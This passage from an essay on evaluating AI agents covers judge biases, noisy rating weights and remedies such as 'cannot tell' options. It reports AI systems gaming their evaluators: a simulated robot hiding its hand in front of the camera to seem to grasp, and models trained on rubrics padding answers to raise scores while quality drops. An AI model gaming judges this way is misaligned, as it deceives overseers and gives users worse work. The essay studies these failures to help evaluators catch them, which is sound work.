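| Dictionary with 20,000 entries, torn cover | $27 | $20 |
| Dictionary with 10,000 entries, like new | $19 | $24 |
| Programmer with 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer with 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

Students who saw a single dictionary probably didn't know whether 10,000 entries was a lot, so they judged it by the cover. Those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries. Two of the four differences (for the dictionaries judged alone and the programmers judged together) could be due to chance. But in both studies, the change between judging together and judging alone was too large to be due to chance.

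Evaluators can learn most from a third experiment, in which 202 students priced CD players. Player A had less distortion (0.003% against 0.01%), but player B held more discs (20 against 5). Students who saw only one player offered more for B, while students who saw both offered more for A. Hsee then told other students that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. These students offered more for A even when they saw only one player.

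An LLM judge that grades one agent at a time may be like a student with one dictionary. If an agent ran 12 tests, the judge can't do much with that number without knowing whether agents usually run 3 or 40. Giving the judge only the average is less helpful than giving it the range. Hsee and colleagues argue that people who know only the average tend to sort values into good and bad, so two similar scores on either side of the average look very different, while two scores above it look much the same.

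BASALT judges always compare two videos, which should help them judge something like efficiency, but only if the videos show it. Hsee's students, by contrast, had both numbers in front of them.

Hsee (1998) also found that people who saw only one of two dinnerware sets rated a set of 24 intact pieces above one with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, and the preference reversed when people saw both sets. Judges who see one agent at a time might similarly mark down an agent that did more work but left some of it visibly unfinished. But extra work can do harm. A false claim in a long report may mislead a reader who doesn't spot it, whereas an owner can throw away a broken plate.

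### Confident answers and factual errors

Sometimes the judge doesn't know the hidden attribute and guesses it from a visible one. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this attribute substitution in *Representativeness Revisited* (2002). A person faced with a hard question answers an easier one instead, usually without noticing.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone makes text seem more accurate. They had language models write under hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each response, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

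The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive responses. They also thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found that they contained fewer. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers concede that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased. Complex language, though a sign of sophistication, made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

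Assertiveness also correlated with ratings of overall quality at 0.68. That alone doesn't show that tone raises ratings, since better answers may also be more confident. The hidden instructions provide better evidence, because responses written to sound cautious got the lowest ratings. But those instructions also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

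In an earlier part of the study, Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing to answer had the largest effect, and factual errors had a much smaller one. People may care less about facts than about getting an answer, but factual errors could also have had less effect because they are harder to spot. Crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 for refusals and only 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement.

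### How noisy answers shrink a weight

Let *T* be an agent's real thoroughness, and let *X* = *T* + *e* be a judge's answer, where *e* is an error unrelated to anything else. The reliability of the answers is the share of their variation that reflects real differences between agents:

*r* = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*e*)).

If thoroughness has a true weight of *β* in the overall verdict *Y*, and the attributes are unrelated, a linear regression on the judges' answers gives

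*b* = Cov(*X*, *Y*) / Var(*X*) = *βr*.

The fitted weight therefore shrinks in proportion to the reliability of the answers. In this example, thoroughness matters more than style, but judges find it much harder to see. The real differences between agents are equally large on both attributes:

| Attribute | True weight | Reliability | Fitted weight, attributes unrelated | Fitted weight, attributes correlated at 0.5 |
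|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Style | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

Suppose agent A is one point ahead on thoroughness and agent B is one point ahead on style. A is ahead overall by 0.4 under the true weights, but B is ahead by 0.04 under the fitted weights for unrelated attributes.

The distortion is larger when thorough agents also tend to have good style. Style then partly predicts thoroughness, so it gains some of the weight that thoroughness loses, and its fitted weight ends up higher than its true weight. Style would get a fitted weight of 0.25 even if it had no effect on the verdict.

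The order of the weights also depends on the scale. If an evaluator rescales the answers so that both attributes vary equally, and the attributes are unrelated, the weights are 0.71 for thoroughness and 0.57 for style. Thoroughness still has the larger weight, but the gap is much smaller than it should be.

For predicting verdicts, it makes sense to give a smaller weight to an answer that is half noise. But an engineer who mistakes 0.50 and 0.54 for measures of importance might decide to improve the agent's style first.

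The shrinkage also requires verdicts that reflect real thoroughness better than the answers do. For example, the verdicts might come from people who used a program for a week, and the answers from judges who watched a short video. If one judge gives both and misjudges thoroughness, the same error makes both the answer and the verdict wrong, so the weight need not shrink.

An evaluator can estimate reliability by having two judges answer the same question independently and correlating their answers. If the attributes are unrelated, dividing the fitted weight by the reliability recovers the true weight (0.50 / 0.5 = 1.0). The correction fails if a confident tone misleads both judges, because their shared mistake inflates the reliability estimate.

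In the study by Hosking and colleagues, one group marked errors and another gave overall ratings, so noise may explain part of the low weight for factual errors. The study's agreement figures aren't reliabilities in this sense, so they can't be used to correct that weight. Cao and colleagues found that LLM judges also agree less about correctness than about most attributes, so the judges' fitted weights are open to the same doubt.

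### When the camera or the code hides a failure

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot from 2017 that learned from people's judgements of its behaviour. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Asking people whether the hand was holding the object would probably have produced the same wrong answer. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

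Judges of software face a similar difficulty, because code that looks fine can produce a game that freezes. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared an LLM judge's choices with people's votes on 6,858 pairs of web applications. They had an AI agent use each application for up to 30 steps, such as clicking a button or typing, and gave the judge a record of the session.

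Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the votes 65.6% of the time when judging from the code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with the record of use. For another judge, GPT 5.6 Luna, the extra evidence made no significant difference. Using the software therefore added little or nothing to what a screenshot provides. The voters spent one to ten minutes with the websites and may have been swayed by appearance themselves, so agreeing with them doesn't prove that a judge noticed hidden faults.

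A second test is more informative about hidden faults. The researchers collected 412 requirements for games, such as that the player must be able to stand on platforms, and people checked whether each one worked. GPT 5.6 Sol identified 71.1% of the broken requirements when it could play the game and 63.0% from the code alone. It identified 92.1% of the working requirements when it could play and 91.0% from the code. Playing the game mainly helped it find faults, as we would expect if code often looks right when it isn't.

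Even so, GPT 5.6 Sol missed nearly three in ten broken requirements. The list also favoured this method, because the broken requirements came from users' complaints and so covered only faults that users had noticed. Clicking through an online shop probably wouldn't reveal, for example, that it stores passwords insecurely.

An agent also has to be good at using the software. Chi and colleagues found that even random clicks can help, but more careful use generally helped more. They also cite WebDevJudge, an earlier benchmark, in which an agent that operated websites did worse than the best judges that didn't operate them, because it made mistakes in planning and carrying out its actions.

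### What happens when developers train on the scores

A preference for visible attributes does more damage when developers train agents on the judges' scores. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a similar problem with pay in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). If an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, a bonus for those tasks draws effort away from the others. Paying teachers according to test scores, for instance, may mean pupils learn less of what the tests don't cover. A fixed wage can therefore work better than a bonus, even when the employer can measure one task well.

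The weights for thoroughness and style show how this could happen with an AI agent. Suppose the agent has ten units of effort, and each unit adds one point to whichever attribute it goes into. Ten units of thoroughness are worth 10 by the true weights, and ten units of style are worth 6. They score 5.0 and 5.4 by the fitted weights for unrelated attributes. Training that maximises the score would therefore move all the effort into style, lowering the true value from 10 to 6.

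In practice, effort on each attribute would probably have diminishing returns, so the agent would work on both but still put too much effort into style. Rough weights often do little harm when an evaluator ranks existing agents. They are more dangerous in training, because training pushes the agent towards the behaviour that gains most from any error in the weights.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a model trained on a rubric for answers to medical questions. The model's score for coverage rose by five points, but its score for appropriateness, which the training had not used, fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting value. The same judge gave both scores, so the difference came from what the judge checked.

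The trained model wrote four times as much as it had before training. Its answer to a message about a baby with a fever ran to more than 10,000 characters and still failed both of the physicians' criteria. When a score adds points for every item covered, a longer answer can gain points by covering more items without losing any for burying the advice that a worried parent needs.

Two LLM judges working without a rubric preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all. A preference for long answers can't explain this, because the untrained model's answers were much shorter.

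*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of such failures. A weak judge may credit the model with meeting criteria it hasn't met. But even with a strong judge, the model can improve on the listed criteria while its answers become less precise, relevant or concise. A trained model in that study won when strong judges used the rubric and lost when similar judges compared the answers without it. Better judges reduced the problem but didn't remove it. This is a good reason to keep collecting overall verdicts even when training uses a rubric.

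A growing gap between judges can be a warning sign. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a similar measure for the physicians' criteria rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterwards.

*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so that the model never trains on one fixed list. This may stop the model from exploiting weaknesses in particular criteria, but it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing a rubric's defects before training starts.

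Developers can also change what the reward is based on. Chi and colleagues trained one model with a reward based on a website's code and another with a reward based only on recordings of the site in use. The model trained on recordings wrote 35.7% less code than the other, and 88.5% of its websites built successfully, compared with 81.3%. Each model scored higher on its own type of reward, so these neutral measures are more useful for comparing them. A reward that ignores the code can't reward padding in it, though a model could still learn to make websites that merely look good in a recording.

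### Whether attribute questions help

An attribute question can make judges look for something they would otherwise miss. In 2021, the organisers' baseline agent learned to walk up to waterfalls but rarely made one. A video that ends in front of a natural waterfall can look like a success. On the 2022 form, judges answer whether the player ended the video looking at a waterfall the player had made. To answer properly, they have to check whether the player poured the water.

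But asking about an attribute can't help a judge who lacks the evidence to assess it. A judge who has no idea which agent was more thorough can still choose one, and that guess may look like an observation. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers directly about factual errors, and an assertive tone still misled them.

Forms also tend to have more questions about visible attributes, because such questions are easier to write. The house form has four about appearance or materials, but none specifically about whether the house has a door.

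The most useful questions can be answered by observation rather than impression. A judge asked which agent was more thorough may guess, but anyone with the log can check whether an agent ran the tests again after its last change. However, that check covers only a small part of thoroughness, and an agent trained on it may learn to run the tests and ignore the results.

### Choosing a remedy

Before changing anything, an evaluator can find out why judges overlook an attribute. For example, the evaluator could choose videos of animal pens with a gap that few judges notice, and tell half of the judges that the animals can escape. If their verdicts differ from those of the other half, judges care about the gap but had missed it. If not, they give it little weight. The evaluator could also make the fence in the video look scruffier while keeping the gap the same. If more judges then say that the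 animals can escape, they are inferring security from the fence's appearance.

When judges lack evidence, a program or another agent may be able to collect it, though a program can check only what somebody can define. A program with access to the Minecraft world could compare the village before and after the agent's visit and list the damage. In the experiments by Chi and colleagues, agents that could play a broken game repaired 75.5% of its faults within five attempts, while agents that only reread the code repaired 55.4%.

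Longer inspection helps if the evidence is available and judges are skimming. Paying more for each comparison may not make judges look longer. The organisers paid for 15 minutes but judges spent about five, and under a fixed fee the fastest judges earn the most per hour. The organisers could instead require the videos to play to the end, or save the finished world and let judges walk around in it, since a judge who walks around the pen has a good chance of finding the gap.

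Evaluators can also correct for style by setting the fitted weight of length or formatting to 0, as they might for human-likeness. This works badly if style is a clue to something that the judges' answers measure poorly. In the example with correlated attributes, style got a weight of 0.25 even though it had no effect on the verdict. Removing that weight would remove credit that agents had earned by being thorough.

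It is safer to vary the style and keep the content the same. An evaluator could have a report rewritten at half the length or in a more cautious tone, check that the new version makes the same claims, and see how much the ratings change. This measures the effect of style directly, but the evaluator would have to repeat it for other kinds of work.

A "cannot tell" option keeps guesses out of the data. The BASALT form offers Draw and N/A, but its instructions don't reserve either for a judge who couldn't see the answer. Suppose one agent in every pair is more thorough, and judges can see which one it is in half the pairs but guess at random in the rest. The guesses halve the fitted weight, just as a reliability of 0.5 does. If judges mark the pairs they can't judge "cannot tell" instead, the evaluator can estimate the weight correctly from the remaining pairs, as long as those are typical.

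The evaluator also has to decide how to score "cannot tell" answers. Chi and colleagues let their LLM judges mark a requirement as working, broken or "unverifiable". If agents lose a point for a visible failure but nothing for an unverifiable one, training will favour agents whose failures nobody can see. An unverifiable answer should therefore lead to another check or, if that is impossible, earn no more credit than a failure. This is harsh on an agent that did good work the judge could not verify, but it gives developers a reason to build agents whose work people can check.
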